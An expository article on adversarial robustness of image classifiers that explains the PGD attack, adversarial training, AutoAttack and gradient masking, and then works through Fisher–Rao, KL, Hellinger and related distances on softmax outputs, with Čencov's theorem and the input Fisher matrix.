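# The geometry of softmax outputs and adversarial robustness

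## Classifiers, softmax probabilities and adversarial examples

A neural-network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns a probability to each of a fixed list of classes. An attacker can often change its answer by altering the photograph so slightly that nobody would notice. Such altered inputs are called adversarial examples, and a classifier is robust to the extent that it still classifies them correctly. Information geometry, a branch of mathematics, treats a family of probability distributions as a space with distances. It gives an exact measure of how far a classifier's predicted probabilities move when the input changes. Researchers have tried to use that measure to make classifiers more robust, with mixed results.

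### From an input to a decision

Once training has fixed the weights, a classifier is just a function. The input $x$ is a long list of numbers (for an image, the brightness of each pixel in each colour). From these the network computes $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class, called logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

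Every $p_i$ is positive and together they add up to 1.

If an image has logits of 3, 2 and 0 for the classes cat, dog and truck, the exponentials are about 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which sum to about 28.47. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives probabilities of about 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The classifier's decision is the class with the highest probability, here cat. Picot, Messina and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness via Fisher-Rao Regularization*, call the probabilities soft and the decision hard. The decision discards most of the distribution. For example, logits of 3, 0 and 2 would swap the probabilities of dog and truck, but the decision would still be cat.

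Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three leaves the probabilities unchanged. Multiplying the logits does change the probabilities. With logits of 30, 20 and 0, the decision is still cat, but its probability is now 0.99995. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that anyone can rescale a classifier like this without changing any of its decisions. The decision boundaries, where two classes tie for the highest probability, stay in place, so a very confident network need not be robust.

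### What the attacker may change

The definition of an adversarial example needs a rule about what the attacker may do. Without one, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a truck, and "truck" would be the right answer. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) calls the full set of rules a threat model and divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities.

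An attacker usually wants any wrong answer, though a "targeted" attacker wants one particular wrong class. The standard assumption, called "white-box", is that the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a full description of the defence. This follows an old rule of cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

Capabilities come down to a ball around the original input. Suppose the classifier gives $x$ its correct label $y$. A change $\delta$ produces an adversarial example if

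$$\arg\max_k \, p_k(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ sets the shape of the ball, and $\varepsilon$ sets its radius. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the most common choice, the size of a change is the largest change to any single number in the input, so the attacker may change every pixel as long as none changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary Euclidean length.

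Most of the experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour photographs 32 pixels square, in ten classes. The standard limit on perturbations is $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may go up or down by at most 8 levels. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit and also an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and changing every one of them by 8/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the $\ell_2$ limit. A theorem about small Euclidean steps may therefore not apply to an experiment at 8/255.

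Real attackers don't have to stay inside a norm ball, and Carlini and colleagues say that the setting is very limited. They defend it because it is precise, and because a classifier that fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a less restricted one.

### Projected gradient descent

To find a damaging $\delta$, an attacker usually tries to increase the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, which grows as the probability of the correct class falls. In the cat example, the loss is about 0.35. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss.

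The crudest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step that moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps.

1. Start from a random point inside the ball around $x$.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input.
3. Move each pixel by a small fixed amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
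4. If a pixel is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

(The name is confusing, since the attacker is climbing. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how much this matters by starting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several test images. The peaks it reached were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no outliers. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. That conclusion has held up fairly well for their own networks, but it does not hold for every network.

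### Adversarial training

The same authors wrote defence and attack as a single problem. With $\theta$ for the weights and $L$ for the loss:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images the attack produces. For each batch, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights on the perturbed images instead of the clean ones. Danskin's theorem implies that this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss function is smooth and PGD has found the maximum. Neither condition is strictly true of a neural network, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the adversarial loss fall steadily.

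A wide residual network trained normally on CIFAR-10 reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images. The same architecture was also trained against 7-step PGD, with steps of 2 pixel levels and a limit of 8. It got 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against 7-step PGD and 45.8% against 20-step PGD. Training on FGSM examples alone takes much less computation, but at this perturbation size the networks overfitted to the narrow set of changes that FGSM produces and had no robustness against PGD.

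### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right for *every* allowed perturbation. Computing robust accuracy exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that this gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack may have missed an adversarial example that exists. The sequence 56.1, 50.0, 45.8 above comes from one network under increasingly strong attacks.

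A reported robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the network, and comparing two defences requires a common attack. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this purpose. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so that nobody has to tune anything:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same algorithm on a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect;
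- an attack called FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8.

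AutoAttack at 8/255 is still the usual test. A very large network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained with 300 million extra synthetic images leads the current RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Typical results are far lower. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports averages of 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy across 98 CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard. The clean accuracy of these robust models was on average 7.59 points lower than that of normally trained networks with the same or a similar architecture. For a small network, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, using a low-compute form of adversarial training on a ResNet-18. Differences in network size and the amount of training data can easily matter more than a gain of one or two points claimed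 for a new method.

### Gradient masking

PGD depends on useful gradients. If a defence ruins the gradients but leaves the adversarial examples in place, PGD fails and the defence looks robust, a problem called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on ruined gradients, and the paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. The paper found no such problem with adversarial training.

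Some of those defences ruined the gradients by design, with random or non-differentiable steps. But softmax can do it unaided. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i .$$

If $p_y$ is very close to 1, then $p_y - 1$ and all the other $p_i$ are very close to 0, so the whole expression is too. In the $\ell_\infty$ setting, each PGD step uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient does no harm, but a gradient of exactly zero has no sign to use. If the logits of the cat example are multiplied by 100, to 300, 200 and 0, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of cat to exactly 1. The attack then has no direction to follow, even though the decision boundary hasn't moved. This state, in which one probability is so close to 1 that the outputs barely respond to the input, is called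 saturation.

Croce and Hein showed the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly all of its gradient entries were zero, and PGD on the cross-entropy loss did almost nothing. Dividing the logits by a constant, which leaves every decision unchanged, was enough to make the attack work. Their results for this model, for a saturation-free comparison by Mądry and colleagues and for a defence by Pang and colleagues show how much depends on the choice of attack:

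| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Self-adjusting PGD, cross-entropy | Self-adjusting PGD, logit ratio | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

The model in the last row has no robustness, but testing with only the cross-entropy attack would rank it first by a wide margin. The Square Attack results reveal the problem in both of the lower rows. Square Attack is a random search with no access to gradients, so it should be weaker than an attack that has them, but here it is much stronger. Athalye and colleagues list this as a warning sign of gradient masking, along with a one-step attack that beats a many-step one and an attack that still fails on some images when it can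 change them without limit.

Passing AutoAttack does not prove robustness either. Croce and Hein offer it as the minimum test for a new defence, and Carlini and colleagues insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. A recent example is MeanSparse, the second entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. It scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, above the first entry, but 73.10% under a version of PGD adapted to its extra component.

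### The top class and the whole distribution

An attacker succeeds by changing the top class, whatever happens to the other probabilities. A geometric distance such as the Fisher–Rao distance, which is built from a rule for small steps called the Fisher metric, instead depends on how all the probabilities change together. Picot and colleagues connect the two, writing that perturbations clearly won't alter the decision at an input if the probabilities change little around it, but that an attacker can exploit sharp changes. They built a training penalty on this idea.

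The size of the change in the probabilities does not by itself determine whether the predicted class changes. Suppose an image has logits 2.05, 2 and 0, so that the classifier assigns probability 0.481 to cat and 0.457 to dog. A perturbation that swaps the first two logits moves no probability by more than 0.024, yet it changes the prediction to dog. For the earlier image, changing the logits from 3, 2, 0 to 3, 0, 2 moves two of the probabilities by 0.22 each, and the prediction is still cat. This raises the questions of when limiting the movement of the whole distribution keeps the top class in place, and whether training a network to limit that movement raises its robust accuracy beyond what adversarial training already achieves.

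## Distances between probability distributions over classes

Measures of how far a classifier's probabilities have moved can give very different results, especially for predictions that are close to certain. The Fisher–Rao distance has the strongest theoretical argument for it, as well as a simple formula.

### The simplex and the Fisher metric

The probability simplex is the set of all probability distributions over $K$ classes. With two classes it is a line segment, with three a triangle, and with four a tetrahedron. At each corner, one class has probability 1 and the rest have 0. Softmax probabilities are always positive, so apart from rounding they never reach a corner or an edge.

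Take a tiny step that changes each $p_i$ by $dp_i$. The changes must add up to zero, since the probabilities still have to sum to 1. The Fisher metric gives this step the squared length

$$ds^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}.$$

Dividing by $p_i$ gives more weight to changes in small probabilities. Moving 0.001 of probability from cat to dog has length 0.002 if the two classes start at 0.5 each. If they start at 0.99 and 0.01, the same transfer has length 0.010, because it raises the probability of dog by a tenth of its value. The ratio $dp_i/p_i$ is the relative change in the probability of class $i$, and $ds^2$ is the average of its square over labels drawn from $p$. The formula comes from statistics, where this average is called the Fisher information.

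The Fisher–Rao distance between two distributions is the length of the shortest path between them, where the length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its tiny steps. Harold Hotelling suggested a distance of this kind in 1930 and C. R. Rao did so again in 1945, according to the survey *On Closed-Form Expressions for the Fisher–Rao Distance* (Miyamoto, Meneghetti and colleagues, 2023).

### From the simplex to a sphere

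Finding the shortest path under a metric that varies from point to point usually requires solving differential equations. For distributions over classes, a change of variables avoids this.

1. Put $u_i = 2\sqrt{p_i}$. Then $\sum_i u_i^2 = 4\sum_i p_i = 4$, so the point $u$ lies on a sphere of radius 2 around the origin, in the part where no coordinate is negative.
2. Differentiating gives $du_i = dp_i/\sqrt{p_i}$, and therefore $\sum_i du_i^2 = \sum_i dp_i^2/p_i$. The left side is ordinary squared length and the right side is the Fisher metric, so every path has the same length on the sphere as it had in the simplex.
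3. The shortest path between two points on a sphere is the shorter arc of the great circle through them. This arc must also correspond to a path in the simplex, a condition that *One-Step Generation via Riemannian Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) checks explicitly. It does, because each point on the arc is a combination of the two endpoints with non-negative weights, so no coordinate can become negative.
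4. The cosine of the angle between the two points is their inner product divided by $2 \times 2$, which comes to $\sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}$. On a sphere of radius 2, the arc is twice as long as the angle.

The result is

$$d(p,q) = 2\arccos\left(\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sqrt{p_i q_i}\right).$$

For three classes, the simplex becomes one eighth of the surface of a sphere. Any two corners are a right angle apart on the sphere because every product $p_i q_i$ is zero, so their distance is $2 \times \pi/2 = \pi$. No two distributions are further apart, regardless of the number of classes.

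The metric is defined only where all the probabilities are positive, because it divides by them. The square-root map is also defined where some are zero, so it extends the distance to the edges and corners of the simplex. The path used in the formula can pass through any distribution in the simplex, including those a particular classifier cannot produce.

For $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$, the sum is $\sqrt{0.45} + \sqrt{0.05} = 0.894$, and the distance is 0.927.

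### Hellinger distance, total variation and KL divergence

The Hellinger distance uses the same sphere but cuts straight through it:

$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}.$$

The Hellinger distance is the length of the chord between the two points, rescaled so that the maximum is 1. Some definitions omit the $1/\sqrt{2}$, so reported values can differ by that factor. Expanding the square gives $H^2 = 1 - \cos(d/2)$, which *GSVD for Geometry-Grounded Dataset Comparison* (2026) uses to convert between the Hellinger and Fisher–Rao distances. The Hellinger distance increases with the Fisher–Rao distance, so both rank any set of pairs in the same order. A detector that flags inputs above a threshold would therefore flag the same inputs with either distance, once the threshold had been converted.

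Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ give to any group of classes. For the running example it is 0.4.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average of log ratios:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

If labels come from $p$, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ measures how strongly they favour $p$ over $q$ on average. The cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$ is a special case: the KL divergence from the corner of the correct class to the classifier's output. KL is not a metric, because it depends on the order of its arguments and can violate the triangle inequality. In the running example, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is 0.368 and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is 0.511.

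### How KL relates to the Fisher–Rao distance

For small steps the two are almost the same thing. Using $\log(1+t) \approx t - t^2/2$,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p+dp) = -\sum_i p_i \log\left(1+\frac{dp_i}{p_i}\right) \approx -\sum_i dp_i + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}.$$

The first sum on the right is zero because the changes in probability sum to zero. The rest is half the squared Fisher length, so $\mathrm{KL} \approx \frac{1}{2}d^2$, and to this order the KL divergence is the same in both directions. Between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.51, 0.49), both quantities are 0.00020. For the larger move between (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), half the squared distance is 0.430, which is 17% above the KL divergence in one direction and 16% below it in the other.

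At any distance, an inequality from Picot and colleagues holds:

$$1 - \cos\left(\frac{d}{2}\right) \le \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

A short proof starts by writing $\cos(d/2)$ as $\sum_i p_i\sqrt{q_i/p_i}$, which is an average weighted by $p$. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, and here the average of the logarithms is $-\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}$. So $\cos(d/2) \ge e^{-\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is at least $1 - \frac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}$.

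The running example gives 0.106 on the left and 0.184 on the right. The bound is fairly loose even for tiny steps, where the right side is about twice the left, but it guarantees that a small KL divergence means a small Fisher–Rao distance. A small Fisher–Rao distance does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If $p$ gives dog a probability of 0.001, $q$ gives it almost nothing, and the other classes keep their relative proportions, the Fisher–Rao distance cannot exceed 0.064. KL grows without limit as $q$'s probability for dog shrinks, though only logarithmically.

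### Distance between centred logits

It is also possible to ignore the probabilities and compare logits. Since adding a constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, the comparison has to remove that constant first, by subtracting the average logit from each. The ordinary Euclidean distance between two sets of centred logits then depends only on the two distributions. In terms of probabilities, the centred logit of class $i$ is

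$$\log p_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j .$$

*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Euclidean distance between centred logits is the Aitchison distance, which statisticians use for data made up of proportions. For (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5), the centred logits are (1.10, −1.10) and (0, 0), and the distance is 1.554.

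Logits also show what the Fisher metric measures inside a classifier. If each logit changes by a small amount $dz_i$, softmax changes the probabilities by $dp_i = p_i\,(dz_i - \sum_j p_j\,dz_j)$. Substituting this into the Fisher metric gives

$$ds^2 = \sum_i p_i\left(dz_i - \sum_j p_j\,dz_j\right)^2.$$

This is the variance of the logit changes, with each class weighted by its probability. If one class has nearly all the probability, the variance is close to zero unless the logit changes are very large.

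With two classes the effect is easy to see. Let $h$ be the gap between the two logits. Picot and colleagues derive the distance as

$$d = 2\left|\arctan\left(e^{h'/2}\right) - \arctan\left(e^{h/2}\right)\right|,$$

which is never more than half the change in the gap. Widening the gap from 0 to 2 moves the output a Fisher–Rao distance of 0.866. Widening it from 10 to 12 moves the output only 0.0085, about a hundred times less. The centred-logit distance is 1.414 in both cases. Dividing by $p_i$ does magnify changes to small probabilities, but near a corner softmax shrinks those changes faster than the division can magnify them.

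### What happens near the corners

The table compares all these measures on four pairs of two-class distributions. The first column gives the probability of cat under $p$ and then under $q$.

| Probability of cat | Fisher–Rao | $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)$ | $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,p)$ | Hellinger | Total variation | Centred logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.927 | 0.368 | 0.511 | 0.325 | 0.400 | 1.554 |
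| 0.99 and 0.01 | 2.741 | 4.503 | 4.503 | 0.895 | 0.980 | 6.498 |
| $1-10^{-8}$ and $10^{-8}$ | 3.141 | 18.42 | 18.42 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 26.05 |
| 0.999 and 0.999999 | 0.061 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 4.885 |

The second and third rows are pairs near opposite corners. As the predictions get more certain, the Fisher–Rao distance approaches its maximum of $\pi$, while KL and the centred-logit distance keep growing. Navas (2026), in *Estimators from Convex Geometries of the Simplex*, explains that this matters when a statistician averages many distributions by minimising squared distance, because a bounded distance limits how far a single outlier can pull the result.

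In the last row, both distributions are near the *same* corner. Going from 99.9% cat to 99.9999% cat is a small change under every measure except centred logits, where it is more than three times as large as going from 90% to an even split. This sensitivity is acceptable if the aim is to compare the insides of networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained student networks to imitate a teacher network and found that matching logits preserved the structure of the teacher's internal representations better than matching probabilities under KL, so tiny probabilities evidently carry some of that structure.

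The same authors prove that the squared centred-logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence. If no probability falls below some floor $\tau$, the squared distance is also at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. They need this assumption for the upper bound. With a floor of 0.001, the factor is about 190,000, and the authors say the bound gives no useful control in practice.

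For training losses, the relevant distance is from the corner of the correct class. *The Fisher–Rao Loss for Learning under Label Noise* (Miyamoto, Meneghetti and Costa, 2022) compares four losses that depend only on the probability $p_y$ of the labelled class. From smallest to largest, they are always in this order: total variation, a squared Hellinger distance, a quarter of the squared Fisher–Rao distance, and cross-entropy. At $p_y = 0.99$ all four are about 0.010. At $p_y = 0.01$ they are 0.99, 1.80, 2.16 and 4.61, and as $p_y$ falls further, only cross-entropy grows without limit. If the label is wrong, cross-entropy therefore penalizes a confident and correct classifier the most of the four. Total variation is the most robust to wrong labels, but it trains slowly, and Miyamoto et al. argue for the Fisher–Rao loss as a compromise.

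### Čencov's theorem

The Fisher metric is one of infinitely many possible metrics, and the main reason to prefer it is a uniqueness theorem by Nikolai Čencov (often spelled Chentsov).

Suppose we replace each "cat" label with "tabby" or "black" by tossing a fair coin. There is now one more class, and the probability of cat is split equally between the two new labels. The coin toss doesn't depend on which distribution produced the original label, so the new labels contain no extra evidence about that distribution. Arguably, then, this relabelling should not change the distance between two distributions.

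The Fisher metric passes this test. Each half has probability $p/2$ and changes by $dp/2$, and

$$2 \times \frac{(dp/2)^2}{p/2} = \frac{dp^2}{p}.$$

Euclidean distance and centred-logit distance both change when a class is split into two equal halves. Splitting cat this way reduces its contribution to the squared Euclidean length from $dp^2$ to $dp^2/2$. Splitting the first class in (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) raises the centred-logit distance between them from 1.554 to 1.794.

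A relabelling of this kind, which divides classes into subclasses in fixed proportions, is called a Markov embedding. Montúfar, Rauh and Ay (2014), in *On the Fisher Metric of Conditional Probability Polytopes*, state the theorem as follows. Choose a Riemannian metric, meaning a smoothly varying rule that gives every small step a squared length through an inner product, on the interior of the simplex for each number of classes from two upwards. If every Markov embedding preserves lengths, then there is a single constant $C > 0$ such that every one of these metrics is

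$$C\sum_i \frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}.$$

Conversely, all metrics of this form have the property. The constant is a convention, and using a sphere of radius 1 instead of 2 would halve all the distances. Čencov's own version, Theorem 11.1 of his book, is in the language of category theory. *The uniqueness of the Fisher metric as information metric* (2013) restates it more simply in the terms of Shun-ichi Amari and Hiroshi Nagaoka.

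*The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) outlines a proof that starts at the uniform distribution. Swapping two classes leaves this distribution unchanged, so by symmetry the metric there must be a constant times $\sum_i dp_i^2$. Splitting the first class of (0.9, 0.1) into nine equal parts gives the uniform distribution over ten classes, where the form of the metric is already known. A step of $(t, -t)$ becomes nine changes of $t/9$ and one of $-t$, whose squares add up to $\frac{10}{9}t^2$. The Fisher metric gives the original step a squared length of $t^2/0.9 + t^2/0.1$, which is exactly ten times that sum. The same method works for any distribution with rational probabilities. Splitting uniform distributions into larger uniform ones determines how the constants depend on the number of classes, and continuity extends the result to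 the remaining distributions.

Statisticians usually state the condition in terms of sufficient statistics. A summary of the data is sufficient if it keeps all the information in the data about which distribution they came from. Dropping the coin toss and recording only "cat" gives a sufficient summary. The theorem then requires that sufficient summaries leave distances unchanged. Every Riemannian metric is independent of the choice of coordinates, so this weaker property, though sometimes cited in favor of the Fisher metric, is not a reason to prefer it over other Riemannian metrics.

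### What the theorem justifies

Čencov's theorem gives a good reason to prefer the Fisher metric to other Riemannian metrics on the simplex if you want the invariance, but no reason to prefer the Fisher–Rao distance to KL divergence. KL, Hellinger distance and total variation also pass the coin-toss test, and the theorem doesn't rule them out because none of them is the path-length distance of a Riemannian metric. It does imply that any smooth divergence with the same invariance agrees with the Fisher metric for small steps, up to a constant, as KL did above. The theorem therefore supports a training penalty based on KL as much as one based on the Fisher–Rao distance, and any argument for one over the other has to rest on how they behave for large steps or on experiments.

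A classifier is a collection of distributions, one for each input, and Lebanon (2012) points out in *An Extended Čencov-Campbell Characterization of Conditional Information Geometry* that the original theorem does not cover such conditional models. Montúfar and colleagues tried three ways of extending it, which all led to a sum of Fisher metrics over the inputs but differed in how much weight each input gets. These extensions matter for comparing two classifiers, but the original theorem is enough for an adversarial perturbation, which moves the output of one classifier from one point of the simplex to another.

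The more serious limitation is that the invariance concerns inference from sampled labels. This distance measures how easily someone could tell two distributions apart by seeing labels drawn at random from one of them. A deployed classifier usually reports the most probable class instead of sampling a label, and Čencov's conditions don't refer to which class is most probable.

The two perturbations at the end of the previous section show that the Fisher–Rao distance between two outputs does not determine whether the decision changes. Swapping logits of 2.05 and 2 changes the decision from cat to dog, but the distance is only 0.048, and an observer would need on the order of a thousand sampled labels to tell the two distributions apart. Changing the logits from 3, 2, 0 to 3, 0, 2 leaves the decision as cat, although the distance is 0.919 and an observer could tell the distributions apart from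 a handful of labels.

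## What kind of manifold a classifier's outputs form

As an image changes gradually, a classifier's output can follow the shortest path in the Fisher–Rao formula only if the classifier can produce every distribution on that path. Papers in this field use "manifold" for at least three different spaces, and a statement that is true of one can be false of another.

### The simplex, the output image and the input space

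The probability simplex is the same for every $K$-class classifier. It has $K-1$ dimensions, and under the Fisher metric it is a piece of a sphere.

The output image is the set of distributions that a classifier with fixed weights produces as its input varies. Picot and colleagues call this set the statistical manifold, a term for a smoothly parameterised family of probability distributions. Here the parameters are the pixels. A manifold is a space that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension when you zoom in far enough, as the surface of a sphere does.

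The input space contains the images. Its usual geometry measures a change by how much the pixel values change, but we can also measure a small change by how far it moves the output. In this second geometry, many changes have length zero. Tron, Couellan and Puechmorel (2022) work mainly in the input space in *Canonical foliations of neural networks*.

Picot and colleagues illustrate their manifold with a two-class classifier by plotting the probability of one class against the input. The plot is steep for a fragile classifier and flatter for a more robust one. It shows sensitivity well, but it doesn't show the output image, which is a line segment when there are two classes. The steepness is a property of the map from inputs to outputs.

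With ten classes and 3,072 inputs, a classifier's outputs usually fill a solid region of the nine-dimensional simplex rather than a thin curved surface. This happens near any point where small changes to the image can move the output in nine independent directions. Inside that region, the outputs have the geometry of the sphere regardless of which network produced them.

### The input Fisher matrix

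Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the logits, a matrix with one row for each of the $K$ logits and one column for each input coordinate. Each entry is the rate at which that row's logit changes with that column's coordinate. A small input perturbation $\delta$ changes the logits by about $J\delta$.

The squared Fisher length of a small step is the probability-weighted variance of the logit changes, which in matrix notation is $dz^\top(\mathrm{diag}\,p - pp^\top)\,dz$, where $\mathrm{diag}\,p$ has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Putting $dz = J\delta$ gives

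$$ds^2 = \delta^\top G(x)\,\delta, \qquad G(x) = J^\top\left(\mathrm{diag}\,p - pp^\top\right)J.$$

$G(x)$ is the input Fisher matrix. It carries the Fisher metric back from the simplex to the input space. An equivalent definition averages over labels $y$ drawn from the classifier's own output:

$$G(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\nabla_x \log p_y \,\nabla_x \log p_y^\top\right].$$

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) build a robustness score from this matrix in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, and describe the matrix as a variance. Each class has a logit gradient, which is a vector in input space. $G(x)$ is the covariance matrix of these gradients when class $k$ is drawn with probability $p_k$, so it is large when the plausible classes have very different gradients.

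Grementieri and Fioresi (2021) call $G(x)$ the local data matrix in *Model-centric Data Manifold*. They define it alongside the better-known Fisher information matrix, which uses derivatives with respect to the weights to describe how changing them affects the output. They aimed to treat inputs and weights on equal terms and to find a low-dimensional surface in input space that connects the points of a dataset. Later papers by Fioresi and others call $G(x)$ the data information matrix.

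With two classes and a logit gap $h$, the formula reduces to

$$G(x) = p(1-p)\,\nabla h\,\nabla h^\top.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split and 0.0099 when one class has probability 0.99. A small step has nonzero length only if it changes the gap.

The two general formulas are mathematically equivalent but can differ in numerical stability. Since $\nabla \log p_k = \nabla p_k/p_k$, computing $G(x)$ from derivatives of the probabilities requires dividing by $p_k$, while the Jacobian formula has no division. Tron, Fioresi and colleagues (2024), in *Cartan moving frames and the data manifolds*, warn that dividing by $p_k$ is unstable at data points, where a trained network often gives some classes almost no probability.

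### At most nine directions on CIFAR-10

A CIFAR-10 image can change in 3,072 independent directions, but $G(x)$ has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues. Adding the same constant to all ten logits leaves the output unchanged, so $\mathrm{diag}\,p - pp^\top$ sends $(1,\dots,1)$ to zero and has rank $K-1 = 9$. Multiplying by $J^\top$ and $J$ to get $G(x)$ cannot raise the rank, so at least 3,063 independent directions have length zero under $G(x)$.

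These directions make up the kernel of $G(x)$, which *Cartan moving frames* characterizes with a short proof. By the second definition, $u^\top G(x)\,u$ is the average over labels of $(\nabla_x \log p_y \cdot u)^2$, which is zero only if every square is zero. A direction $u$ is therefore in the kernel exactly when a small step along it leaves every class probability unchanged to first order.

This helps explain why random noise does much less harm than an attack of the same size. On average, at least 99.7% of a random perturbation's squared Euclidean length lies in the kernel. An attacker who knows the gradients can put the entire perturbation in directions orthogonal to the kernel.

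The low rank also saves computation. On CIFAR-10, $G(x)$ has 9.4 million entries, but its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 10 × 10 matrix built from the inner products of the log-probability gradients. Zhang and colleagues compute the eigenvalues from this smaller matrix.

The nine directions vary from image to image, so a defence cannot work by filtering out nine fixed patterns. The average of $G(x)$ over a dataset can have a much higher rank than any single $G(x)$. Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants in deep neural networks*, studied averages of this kind for very wide networks with random weights. They found that a few eigenvalues were far larger than the rest, and that softmax outputs spread those large eigenvalues apart. A few eigenvalues may therefore dominate the average even when many are nonzero.

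### The quadratic approximation of KL

For small steps, the KL divergence is half the squared Fisher length. In terms of the input, this becomes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G(x)\,\delta.$$

The cat image has logits 3, 2 and 0. If a perturbation raises only the dog logit, by 0.1, the approximation gives 0.00096 and the exact KL divergence is 0.00098. If the perturbation raises it by 1, the approximation gives 0.096 and the exact divergence is 0.109.

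The quadratic approximation does much worse on a confident prediction. Suppose the logits are 30 for cat, 20 for dog and 0 for the third class. Raising the dog logit by 10 produces a tie between cat and dog. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.0023, but the true value is 0.693, about 300 times larger. The approximation is too small because it uses only the probabilities at the starting point, where dog has a probability of 0.000045.

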